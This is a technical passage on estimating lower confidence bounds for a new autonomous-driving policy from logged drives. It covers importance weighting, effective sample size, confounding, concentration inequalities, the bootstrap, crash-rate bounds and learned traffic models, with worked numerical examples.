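Estimated probabilities can also work better than the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the probabilities from the evaluation data itself often reduces the error, because it corrects for chance imbalances in that data. In the original one-step example, a dataset with four brakings in ten records gave an absurd estimate of 1.23 with the true probabilities. With the observed frequencies, 0.4 and 0.6, the weights become 1.5 and 0.67, and the estimate is exactly right at 0.74. Real logs have far too many distinct states for the correction to be this exact.

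### How weights grow with length

If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight grows from about 2,000 after eight seconds to about 13,800 (1.1¹⁰⁰) after ten. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow as fast as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and that dividing by the total weight doesn't prevent this.

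Their remedy is to treat a whole maneuver as one action. If every maneuver lasts at least $J$ steps and both policies carry it out the same way, the ratios inside it are all 1 and only the choices between maneuvers affect the weight. The worst case then falls from $2^H$ to $2^{H/J}$. With two-second maneuvers, a ten-second turn has five choices instead of 100, and a ratio of 1.1 per choice gives a weight of 1.6. In a simulated taxi task on a small grid, three-step maneuvers gave roughly a tenth of the error of single steps.

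This works well for a software release that changes when the car yields but not how it brakes. If the release also changes how the car brakes while yielding, the analyst again needs step-by-step ratios for that maneuver, though not for the others. The method also assumes that the policy keeps to its choice, but many planners choose again ten times a second. Logs of human driving are even harder to use, because people don't choose from a list. An analyst has to label each turn as "yield" or "go" afterwards and assume that yielding has the same consequences whether a human or the software does it. That is a strong assumption if one brakes early and the other late.

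### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights sum to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. It is this small because ten records carry about half the total weight. In the original one-step example, where 20 records have a weight of 3 and 80 have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is 50.

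In medical evaluations, the effective sample size can be far smaller than the number of patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an evaluation of stroke treatments in which 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6, with a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), 500 patients gave an effective sample size of one for a learned policy. Even a policy fitted to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of only 2.46.

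A common rule of thumb, cited in the stroke study, is to stop if the effective sample size is below 10% of the number of records. The effective sample size of 39 from 1,000 records fails this test. The rule is crude because precision depends on the absolute effective sample size. For example, 5% of a million trajectories is plenty, but 10% of 100 is too few to be useful. Still, a low percentage suggests that a few more heavily weighted records could change the estimate, so stopping below 10% is sensible unless the effective sample size is large in absolute terms and no single record dominates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), on evaluating language models, also uses the largest record's share of the total weight to decide whether to proceed. Truncating the largest weights raises the effective sample size but adds no information about the new policy.

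A log can be inadequate even when its effective sample size is high. If all 1,000 records have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the log contains almost nothing that the new policy would do. The problem is visible only in the mean weight, which is 0.01 instead of about 1. In the example with ten heavy records, the mean is 0.995, and only the effective sample size is abnormal. Developers should therefore check both numbers.

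The overall effective sample size can also hide gaps in particular situations. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) argues that analysts need to see which kinds of situations the records with large weights come from. A log of left turns might have an effective sample size of 2,000 overall but only 3 for turns with a cyclist present, which is too small to support any claim about cyclists.

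The 10% rule applies only to estimators that use these weights. An estimator that fits a model of the returns or the traffic can still give an answer when the effective sample size is 1, but it then relies on the model for what the logs don't cover.

### What the driver noticed and the log lacks

*Unobserved confounding* occurs when something missing from the log affected both what the driver did and the outcome. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of highway traffic filmed by drones. Drivers respond to the brake lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show those lights. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds horns and screeching tires, which cameras and lidar don't record.

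Suppose half of the oncoming cars at the left turn are signaling that they will turn off, and the log omits turn signals. Human drivers go two-thirds of the time when they see a signal and one-third of the time otherwise. Going has a return of 0.9 if the oncoming car turns off and 0.1 if it doesn't. A new policy that can't see signals and always goes would average 0.5, but its weighted estimate is 0.63, the average return among the logged drivers who went. The weights average 1 and the effective sample size is half the number of records, so this log passes the earlier checks. More data would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 0.63. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, found in a simulation that the bias of a standard estimator did not shrink as trajectories were added.

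Repeated decisions make the error from confounding much worse. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, measure confounding by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the odds of an action. In the turn-signal example, the odds of going change from 1:2 to 2:1, so $\Gamma$ is 4. They also construct a case in which the actions have no effect and a hidden coin flip decides whether the return is 0 or 1. If the chance of pressing on at each step is 48% when the coin gives 0 and 52% when it gives 1, $\Gamma$ is only about 1.2. After 100 steps, importance weighting would still put the value of always pressing on at 0.9997, when it is really 0.5.

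Nobody can test for a variable that isn't in the data, so the usual approach is to assume a limit on $\Gamma$ and compute the worst case. If the confounding affects a single decision and returns are positive, the simplest lower bound is the estimate divided by $\Gamma$. For the turn signals that gives 0.63 / 4, or 0.16, which is valid but too low to be very useful. Namkoong and colleagues derived a tighter bound. In a simulated sepsis problem, it still separated a better policy from a worse one up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, while the simple bound failed at 1.75. Their assumption that confounding affects only one decision suits a driver who makes one judgment about a gap and then follows a routine, but not one who keeps watching the other driver's face.

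Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compute worst-case bounds for long sequences. According to *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022), existing bounds become extremely conservative when the hidden variable persists over time. This is a problem for driving, where hidden variables such as road wetness or an oncoming driver's impatience persist for the whole turn.

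Shi and colleagues avoid assuming a $\Gamma$ by using a *mediator*, a recorded quantity that carries the action's entire effect and that the hidden variable doesn't directly influence. The method needs cases in which different actions were followed by the same mediator value. This makes the car's measured deceleration hard to use as a mediator for the brake pedal, though it seems a natural choice, because a car that responds reliably to its pedals almost never decelerates the same way after different pedal inputs.

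The best remedy is to use logs from driving software and keep every input it used. With human logs, developers should list what a driver could have noticed that the sensors missed, and calculate the $\Gamma$ at which the lower bound on the policy's performance would fall below the required level. If anything on the list could plausibly have that much influence, they should stop the evaluation.

### Replaying the log

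Many developers avoid weights by putting the new software into a recorded scene and playing back the other road users exactly as they moved. This *log replay* works as long as the software drives much as the original driver did. If the software brakes where the human kept going, the recorded car behind drives into it. Replay can also make the software look better than it is. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed down because the human had started to turn. In the replay, that car slows down even if the software has waited, which leaves the software a gap that wouldn't exist on the road.

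*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of replaying recorded traffic that cannot react to the planner. It rebuilt recorded scenes as 3D simulations and ran four planners through 656 pairs of episodes, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their path. With reactive vehicles, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Of those 195, 98% were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the planner. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance. The four planners ranked the same either way, so replay may be good enough to compare planners even when its collision counts are badly wrong. *AETHER* did not test whether its reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

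A replay result is usable only up to the moment when another road user would have reacted differently. Developers should discard what follows or simulate the reactions with a learned traffic model. When camera images are rebuilt from a log, the distance from the recorded path also limits what can be tested. In *AETHER*, one planner still detected objects nearly as well three meters to the side of that path, but another was reliable only up to two meters.

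### Prediction errors as a substitute

The easiest evaluation measures how much the policy's planned path or steering differs from the human driver's. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why the results often disagree with those of *closed-loop* tests, in which the car's actions determine what it faces next. The error is measured in states the human reached rather than those the policy would reach, and safe choices count as errors when they differ from the human's.

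*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between path error and closed-loop driving score, where −1 would mean that planners with lower error always drove better. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. The score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which simulates four seconds of the plan against replayed traffic, correlated much more strongly with driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners. But its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored close to the maximum on it.

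Such scores become less trustworthy once developers train on them. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of plans that differed in whether the car drove on the wrong side. The wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 meters against traffic, but received almost the same original NAVSIM score as their counterparts. Several planners trained to raise that score got worse at keeping to the correct direction.

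Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran a larger test. They made 82 variants of one driving model by changing its network, sensors, training time and the share of the network randomly switched off. Each variant drove 36 routes, averaging 1.5 km, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score was the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The correlation with the driving score was 0.22 for an error measure that only checks whether the policy steers left, right or straight as the human did. It was 0.56 for a measure that counts steering errors larger than 10% of the human's angle.

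They then gave more weight to errors made where the model was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran each input through the network several times with random parts switched off and calculated how much the outputs varied. A blend of these weighted errors had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and also tracked collisions and infractions better than the other measures. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they instead measured uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagreed.

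That is a real improvement, but a correlation of 0.80 still leaves about a third of the variation in driving score unexplained. All 82 models were variants of one design, so the correlation may be lower across unrelated planners. In tests with small robot cars, the weighted error tracked the driving score best on short staged scenarios, but the plain error tracked it better on longer outdoor routes. Developers can reasonably use the weighted error to choose which candidates to test first, but not to derive a crash rate or a lower bound on return, because it measures disagreement with a human driver rather than what happens when the policy drives.

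## Computing a lower bound by reweighting logged drives

If the logs pass these checks, developers can use them to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return. The rough bound for the left turn was 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. Using that margin means assuming that averages of weighted returns follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when a few drives carry most of the weight. A *concentration inequality* gives a margin without this assumption.

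### Why the standard inequalities fail

The best-known concentration inequality is Hoeffding's. Let $X_i = w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i)$ be the weighted return of drive $i$, $\bar X$ the average over $n$ drives, and $b$ the largest value that a weighted return could possibly take. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi_e) \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is proportional to $b$, even if every drive in the log has a much smaller weight. Suppose a left turn consists of five choices between maneuvers, and the largest ratio at each choice is 3. The largest possible weight is then 3⁵ = 243, and with 10,000 drives the margin is about 3.0. Returns range from 0 to 1, so a margin this large makes the bound useless.

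Longer trajectories are far worse. In the mountain-car test of Thomas and colleagues, each trajectory had 20 steps, and the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316. They computed four 95% lower bounds from the same data, which had a mean of 0.191:

| Inequality | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | −5,831,000 |
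| Maurer and Pontil | Largest possible value, divided by $n$, and the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | A cap on the values, and the sample variance | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are worthless because the return is already known to be at least 0. Anderson's bound is usable but loose. It also requires all trajectories to come from one behavior policy, which is awkward for a company whose logs come from many software releases.

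### Capping the weighted returns

Thomas and colleagues start with returns between 0 and 1, multiply each by its importance weight to get $X_i$, and cap the product at $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. With a cap of 20, a drive with a weight of 300 and a return of 0.9 counts as 20 instead of 270.

Capping biases the estimate, but only downward, and for a lower bound that is harmless:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i] \le \mathbb{E}[X_i] \le \rho(\pi_e).$$

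Any number below the average of the capped values is therefore also below the policy's true performance. The second inequality is an equality if the logs cover everything the new policy would do. If they don't, the missing actions count as if each had led to the worst possible return, which lowers the bound but leaves it valid.

The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so the analyst can divide them by $c$, apply Maurer and Pontil's inequality (the *empirical Bernstein* bound) to the results, and multiply by $c$ again. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

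$$\rho(\pi_e) \ge \bar Y - s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $s_Y$ is the standard deviation of the capped values. The largest possible weight no longer appears.

A high cap makes the last term large, and a low cap pulls down the average. In the mountain-car data the best cap was about 100. But the proof assumes that the cap $c$ is fixed in advance. An analyst who tried many caps on the same data and kept the highest bound would partly be selecting for luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a twentieth of the trajectories and use them to predict what bound each possible $c$ would give on the rest. They then compute the actual bound once, on the remaining trajectories, using the $c$ with the highest predicted bound. They concede that this method is ad hoc, but a poor choice of $c$ lowers the bound without invalidating it.

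The trajectories may come from several behavior policies, each with its own cap if necessary. They must also be independent, which is easy to overlook in driving: fifty left turns by one car on one rainy afternoon are not, because they share the rain, the traffic and perhaps a badly calibrated sensor. A cautious analyst would average the weighted returns within each day and treat each day as one record, although this leaves a much smaller $n$.

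The advertising test needed 2 million trajectories because visitors clicked on less than half a percent of the advertisements, which left most trajectories with a return of zero. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with ten times as many trajectories.

### A worked example with 10,000 drives

Suppose a developer has chosen a cap of 20 and has 10,000 other drives left for the bound. Their capped weighted returns have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For 95% confidence, $\ln(2/0.05)$ is 3.69, and the bound is

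$$0.90 - 1.5\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 3.69}{10{,}000}} - \frac{7 \times 20 \times 3.69}{3 \times 9{,}999} = 0.90 - 0.041 - 0.017 \approx 0.84.$$

With 500 drives and the same mean and standard deviation, the two margins grow to 0.182 and 0.345, and the bound falls to 0.37. The second margin, which scales with the cap, is now the larger of the two. Lowering the cap to 5 would reduce that margin to 0.086, which is worthwhile if it lowers the mean by less than about 0.26. With the original cap, the developer would need about 200,000 drives to reduce the total margin to 0.01.

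The developer can also fix the score that the new policy has to beat and solve for $\delta$, instead of fixing the confidence and computing a bound. With the 10,000 drives, the confidence that the policy's expected return is at least 0.80 is 99.95%, while for 0.86 it is only 74%. Thomas and colleagues plot this confidence for every possible score, which shows a manager how strong the evidence is against each possible drop in performance. The required score and confidence still have to be set before anyone sees the curve.

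*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound that requires no cap, only that the weights have finite variance. For returns between 0 and 1, its margin is $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/(\delta\, n_{\text{eff}})}$, or $\sqrt{19/n_{\text{eff}}}$ at 95% confidence, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. The formula is convenient for a quick check before a full analysis, but the bound is looser than the capped method's when the weights are moderate. For the one-step left turn with 10,000 records, the effective sample size is 5,000 and the margin is 0.06, about twice the capped method's.

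### Bootstrap bounds

Concentration inequalities must hold for every possible distribution, including very unfavorable ones, so they are usually too cautious for the data. The bootstrap instead treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws 500 returns with replacement from a sample of 500 weighted returns, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and records the average. After 2,000 repetitions, the simplest 95% lower bound is the 5th percentile of the averages, which is the 100th smallest.

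Weighted returns are skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones, and for such data the 5th percentile is not quite the right one. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* bootstrap, or BCa, adjusts it with two numbers. The first, $z_0$, depends on how many of the resampled averages lie below the original average, and is zero if exactly half do. The second, $a$, measures skewness by leaving out one drive at a time and seeing how far the average moves. The method then uses the percentile

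$$\beta = \Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\delta}{1 - a(z_0 + z_\delta)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\delta$ is −1.645 for 95% confidence. If both corrections are zero, $\beta$ is 5%. If 52% of the resampled averages lie below the original one and $a$ is 0.02, $\beta$ is 6.7%, and the bound is the 135th smallest average instead of the 100th. For data with a long upper tail, BCa therefore gives a higher lower bound than the simple bootstrap.

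*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared three kinds of 95% lower bound on artificial skewed data, using 100,000 trials and sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The capped bound was never too high. The bound from Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve, was too high less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The BCa bound was too high close to 5% of the time at every sample size, so it used the data most efficiently.

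BCa doesn't guarantee its error rate, which is approximately 5% but higher for some distributions. Thomas and colleagues call methods of this sort "semi-safe", because they would be safe if a false but reasonable assumption were true. They point out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, which is a fair argument for using it. But the artificial data had a much thinner tail than a product of 80 action ratios can have, and a sample of drives can't represent the population if it contains none of the drives that matter. A developer with plenty of logs should prefer the capped bound. With a few hundred drives, the capped bound will often be too low to approve anything, and BCa is then a reasonable basis for a limited trial, though not for a release to the whole fleet.

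### Dividing by the total weight

Analysts who divide by the total weight to steady the estimate are using *self-normalized* weighting:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is a weighted average of logged returns, so it always stays between 0 and 1. In the one-step left turn with ten records, it is 0.66 if the car brakes in one record and 0.82 if it brakes in four, instead of 0.50 and 1.23.

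In exchange, the estimate is biased in small samples, and it can be too high when coverage is incomplete, as with the policy that creeps into the junction. The capped bound doesn't apply to this estimate, because each drive's contribution depends on the weights of all the others. Analysts therefore usually use the bootstrap, recomputing the whole ratio for each resample.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a bound that holds for finite samples, but only for single decisions. It has the form

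$$\rho(\pi_e) \ge B\,(\hat\rho_{\text{SN}} - \varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-x}$. Here $\varepsilon$ grows with the variability of the weights, and $B$ is a factor of at most 1 that corrects for the bias. The analyst computes both by simulating fresh choices from the logged policy, whose probabilities must therefore be known. The proof also assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation. That suits labeling images better than a junction, where both waiting and going may be fine.

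Their experiments compared two ways of choosing among three candidate policies on each of eight real datasets. Choosing by their lower bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset, while choosing by a standard point estimate gave anywhere from 0.21 to 0.91. A point estimate favors candidates whose few heavily weighted records happened to turn out well, and the lower bound penalizes those candidates. A team with several versions of a planner would do well to rank them by the lower bound too.

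### Testing a stream of new policies

Developers usually evaluate more than one policy, training a new candidate when the last one fails its test. The procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for a candidate and keeps the rest for a single test. It returns the candidate if its lower bound reaches the required performance, and otherwise returns no policy. During the search, it predicts the lower bound each policy would get in the test, so it avoids policies that seem to perform very well but differ too much from the logged policy for the test to prove it.

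On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues improved on the initial policy with 900 trajectories using the capped bound. When they repeated the procedure with BCa, adding new trajectories each time, as few as 50 were enough. The procedure approved a policy worse than the initial one in less than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%, and never did so in their two other test problems.

Each test can approve a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$, so the risk accumulates over repeated tests. The original paper bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the risk could be as high as 50% after ten rounds, and after twenty the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

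To keep the total risk over ten rounds at 5%, the developer uses a $\delta$ of 0.005 in each, which lowers the bound in the example with 10,000 drives only from 0.84 to 0.82. Kuzborskij and colleagues make the same correction when they compare several candidates on one dataset. But it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the results of one test influence the next candidate and the developer tests that candidate on the same drives. Thomas and colleagues reuse test data in this way in their experiments and argue that the resulting bias is small. That may be true for a few rounds on mountain car, but a driving team that tunes its planner against one test set for months should assume the bias is large and keep fresh drives for the release decision.

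*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* builds a BCa test into the training of a driving policy. The policy observes its own position and speed and those of six surrounding vehicles, and sets the acceleration and the angle of the front wheels. In each round it drives 39 simulated trajectories, 13 for training and 26 for testing. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proposes a new version of the policy. The program weights the test returns, resamples them 2,000 times and computes a 90% lower bound. If the bound is above the current version's average return, the new version replaces it and the program discards the old data. If not, the program keeps the data and adds the next round's 39 trajectories to it.

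The researchers compared this planner with ordinary PPO, which accepts every update, and with a rule-based planner. They tested two emergencies, a truck cutting in from 15 meters ahead and a car braking hard 10 meters ahead, and ordinary cruising on a congested three-lane freeway. The planner's return was 44.7% higher than PPO's in the cut-in case, 108.2% higher in the braking case and 64.4% higher in cruising. Over 100 test drives per scenario, it had no collisions in either emergency. PPO matched it in the braking case, but its success rate was 20 percentage points lower in the cut-in case and 21 points lower in cruising. Raising the confidence level from 70% to 90% led to fewer updates and steadier improvement.

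These results are good evidence that rejecting doubtful updates helps training, but weaker evidence that the 90% confidence level is accurate, because the comparison doesn't measure how often a bound was too high. The design also gives reasons to doubt the confidence level. The first test of each version uses only 26 trajectories, and data used to test a rejected candidate is reused to test the next one. The score a candidate must beat is also estimated from the same trajectories, so the current version may be better than that score suggests.

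The study also scales returns from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which removes the protection against missing actions. An action that never appears in the test data adds 0 to the average, but on this scale 0 is the score of a mediocre drive. If a candidate would crash in 10% of drives through a maneuver that the current version never performs, its estimate is 0.1 too high, and resampling cannot reveal the error. Rescaling the returns to start at 0 would restore the protection without any drawback.

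PPO keeps each candidate close to the current version by discouraging changes of more than about 20% in any action's probability. Without such a restraint, a policy can improve without the lower bound detecting it. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) trained policies on mountain-car data from a mediocre controller, without keeping them close to that controller's behavior, and tested them on 280 fresh trajectories in each of ten rounds. Two of the three learning methods produced policies that beat the controller, but the self-normalized bootstrap never detected the improvement because the policies differed too much from the controller. Bounds that used a learned model of the car did detect it, in one case by the fourth round.

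### Crashes that the average hides

One crash in 10,000 drives lowers the average return by at most 0.0001. The margin in the worked example was 0.058, nearly 600 times as large. If the spread of weighted returns stayed the same, shrinking the margin to 0.0001 would take about 1.7 billion drives.

The bound implies a limit on the crash rate, but one too weak to justify releasing a car. If a crash scores 0, a policy whose expected return is at least 0.84 can crash in at most 16% of drives.

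More data doesn't solve the problem, because the average return can rise while safety gets worse. Suppose a new version drives slightly faster, which adds 0.001 to the return of every ordinary drive, but crashes ten times in 10,000 drives instead of once. The nine extra crashes lower the average return by at most 0.0009, so the average still rises. With enough data, this version will pass an improvement test because its average return is in fact higher.

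Applying the same method to crashes instead of the return makes the policy look safer than it is, because capping lowers the estimated average. A low estimate is safe only when the average measures something good, such as the return.

Suppose a dangerous maneuver always causes a crash, and the logged driver tries it in one of 10,000 drives while the new policy would try it in one of 100. The new policy's true crash rate is then 1%. Each logged crash has a weight of 100, so the weighted crashes average 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 per drive, which matches the true rate. Capping the weights at 20 lowers the average to 0.002, a fifth of the true rate. More than a third of logs with 10,000 drives would contain no such crash and would give an estimate of zero.

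The solution is to score each drive 1 if it has no crash and 0 if it does, compute a lower bound on the weighted average score, and subtract that bound from 1 to get an upper bound on the crash rate. In this example, ordinary drives have a weight of 0.99, because the new policy drives that way in 99% of cases and the logged policy did so in 99.99%. With 10,000 drives and weights capped at 1, the lower bound on the success rate is about 0.989, so the crash rate is at most about 1.1%. The result is nearly the same whether or not the log contains a crash, because the missing 0.01 of weight counts as failure either way. This also makes the method pessimistic, since even a harmless unfamiliar maneuver would count as a crash until the logs contained enough examples of it.

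### Bounds on the whole distribution

A developer may care about more than crashes, for instance about how bad the worst 5% of drives are. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the entire distribution of returns. For any return $\nu$, they estimate the share of the new policy's drives that would score $\nu$ or less:

$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{R_i \le \nu\}.$$

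The last factor is 1 if drive $i$ scored at most $\nu$ and 0 otherwise. At each $\nu$ the estimate is a weighted average, so methods for bounding averages apply. These methods give upper and lower bounds at several values of $\nu$, with the permitted error divided among them. The bounds extend to the values in between because the share never falls as $\nu$ rises. The result is a band that contains the whole true curve with, say, 95% confidence.

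One can then bound any property of the distribution by finding the worst curve that fits inside the band. Two properties are useful for safety. A *quantile* is the return that a given share of drives, such as the worst 5%, do not exceed. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return within that worst share. All these bounds hold at once, so a developer can look at ten of them and report the most worrying one without a further correction for multiple comparisons.

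In tests on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a small navigation task, the bound on the mean was competitive with the capped bound, although the method was not designed for the mean alone. Bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median, because both quantities depend on the tails of the distribution. Bootstrap versions were much tighter but again had no guarantee.

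Chandak and colleagues can also widen the band to allow for a change of conditions. If moving to another city could change the share of drives below any given return by at most 0.01, they add 0.01 to each side of the band. This allowance is sensible for estimating the median, but it is 100 times a crash rate of one in 10,000.

The band only partly solves the general problem of rare failures. It covers the crash rate, which is the share of drives that score no higher than a crash, but its margins are about as wide as those for the mean. If they are 0.058, as in the worked example, the true share of terrible drives could be 5.8% even if the estimate is zero, so the band gives no information about the worst 5% of drives. CVaR magnifies the effect of crashes, but not by enough. If one in 10,000 drives crashes, crashes make up one in 500 of the worst 5% and lower that group's average score by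 at most 0.002.

The difficulty remains even when the new policy drove all the logged miles itself and every weight is 1. With no crash in $n$ drives, the empirical Bernstein bound on the crash rate is about $8.6/n$. To show that the policy crashes at most once in 10,000 drives, the developer needs 86,000 drives without a crash, and to show that it meets the limit of 1.5 crashes per million left turns, 5.7 million turns without a crash. Formulas designed for counting rare events reduce these numbers to about a third, which is still far more than reweighted logs are likely to supply.

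## Computing a lower bound with a learned model of traffic

When the importance weights vary too much to give a useful bound, developers can simulate the new policy instead of reweighting old drives. They fit a *transition model* to the logs. The model takes the positions and speeds of the road users and the car's action, and predicts how likely each possible situation is a tenth of a second later. The developers begin each simulation in the starting state of a logged drive, let the new policy act, draw the next situation from the model, and repeat these steps until the turn is over. The average return over many simulated drives estimates the policy's expected performance.

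A model makes fuller use of the logs because it learns from single steps rather than whole drives. The deterministic planner that agrees with human drivers 90% of the time probably has no usable trajectory among 5,000 ten-second turns, but about 450,000 of the 500,000 recorded steps show what happened after the action it would have taken. A model can also join parts of different drives. If one driver braked early and another, already moving slowly, waited for the second gap, the model can simulate a car that does both. Developers also don't need the logged drivers' action probabilities.

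However, these methods depend on the model's accuracy. Reweighting gives a noisy estimate that is correct on average if the logs have full coverage, but an inaccurate model can give a biased estimate even when the variance is low.

### Bootstrapping the model

*Bootstrapping with Models* gives a procedure for turning such simulations into a lower bound. For a log of 5,000 drives, it works as follows:

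1. Draw 5,000 drives from the log with replacement.
2. Fit a new transition model to the drawn drives.
3. Simulate the new policy many times in that model and record its average return.
4. Repeat these steps 2,000 times and take the 5th percentile of the averages as the 95% lower bound, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

The researchers tested this on mountain car, with a log from a random policy and an evaluation policy that reached the goal in about 35 steps. They repeated the test 400 times for each log size and found the true value from a million runs. The bound was too high in well under 5% of cases, except with only two trajectories, and it approached the true value with less data than bounds from weights alone. In small logs, however, one weighted method gave a tighter bound. The model assumed that the car would stay where it was after any action missing from the log, which lowers the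 estimate on mountain car because each step before the goal loses a point. The same assumption would be dangerous at a junction, because a car that stays put doesn't hit anything, so developers should choose a default that is bad for the task at hand.

A second test, repeated 100 times for each log size, simulated a point moving between cliffs. The point's true motion was linear, but one version of the model could use only the squares and cubes of each coordinate. Its bound quickly settled at a value that was too low, and more data didn't correct it. A different error could just as easily have made the bound too high. The bootstrap can't reveal such errors because every refitted model shares them. For example, if the model's form forces oncoming cars to keep a constant speed, all 2,000 refitted models will predict that they do.

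The paper also limits how large the bias can be. For returns between 0 and 1,

$$|\hat\rho - \rho(\pi_e)| \le 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[w_t\,\epsilon(s_t,a_t)\big]},$$

where $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and modeled distributions of the next situation, $\epsilon_0$ is the same for the starting state, and $w_t$ is the importance weight up to step $t$. The limit is too loose to subtract from a bound. Putting an oncoming driver's chance of yielding at 50.7% when it is 50% gives a divergence of about 0.0001. If the weighted divergence is that small at each of 100 steps, the formula still allows a bias of 0.28. Its practical use is to show which errors matter, namely those after actions that the new policy takes more often than the logged drivers did. Developers can test the model on held-out drives with the same weights,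 and should use another method if it does badly.

Intervals computed from a learned model can also miss the true value too often when the log is small. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit one model to the whole log, use it to generate many artificial logs, and evaluate the new policy on each. They prove that the resulting intervals reach their stated coverage as the log grows, provided that there are finitely many states and the logs cover everything the new policy does. But in a grid world with a cliff, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time with 50 trajectories and 88% with 200, reaching 95% at 500. Resampling whole trajectories gave 93% coverage with 50, though with wider intervals. The model-based intervals probably fell short because a model fitted by counting gives zero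 probability to any outcome missing from the log. A traffic model fitted to a few hundred turns in which no pedestrian stepped out could likewise give zero probability to one doing so.

### Why new actions are the weak point

A transition model learns what follows an action only from records in which a driver took it. Suppose human drivers accept a very short gap in one of every 1,000 training records, and the new policy does so in 200 of every 1,000 simulated decisions. Because short gaps are so rare in the training data, the model can have a low average prediction error there and still be badly wrong about what follows a fifth of the policy's decisions. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the "action-coverage gap".

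The few records may also be misleading, because people usually have a reason for doing something unusual. In the earlier left-turn example, drivers went more often when they saw a turn signal that the log omits. A model trained on that log learns that oncoming cars turn off two-thirds of the time when the car goes, although the true figure is half. This is the same error as in reweighting. A model trained on cautious drivers can therefore produce traffic that gives way too readily to a bold policy.

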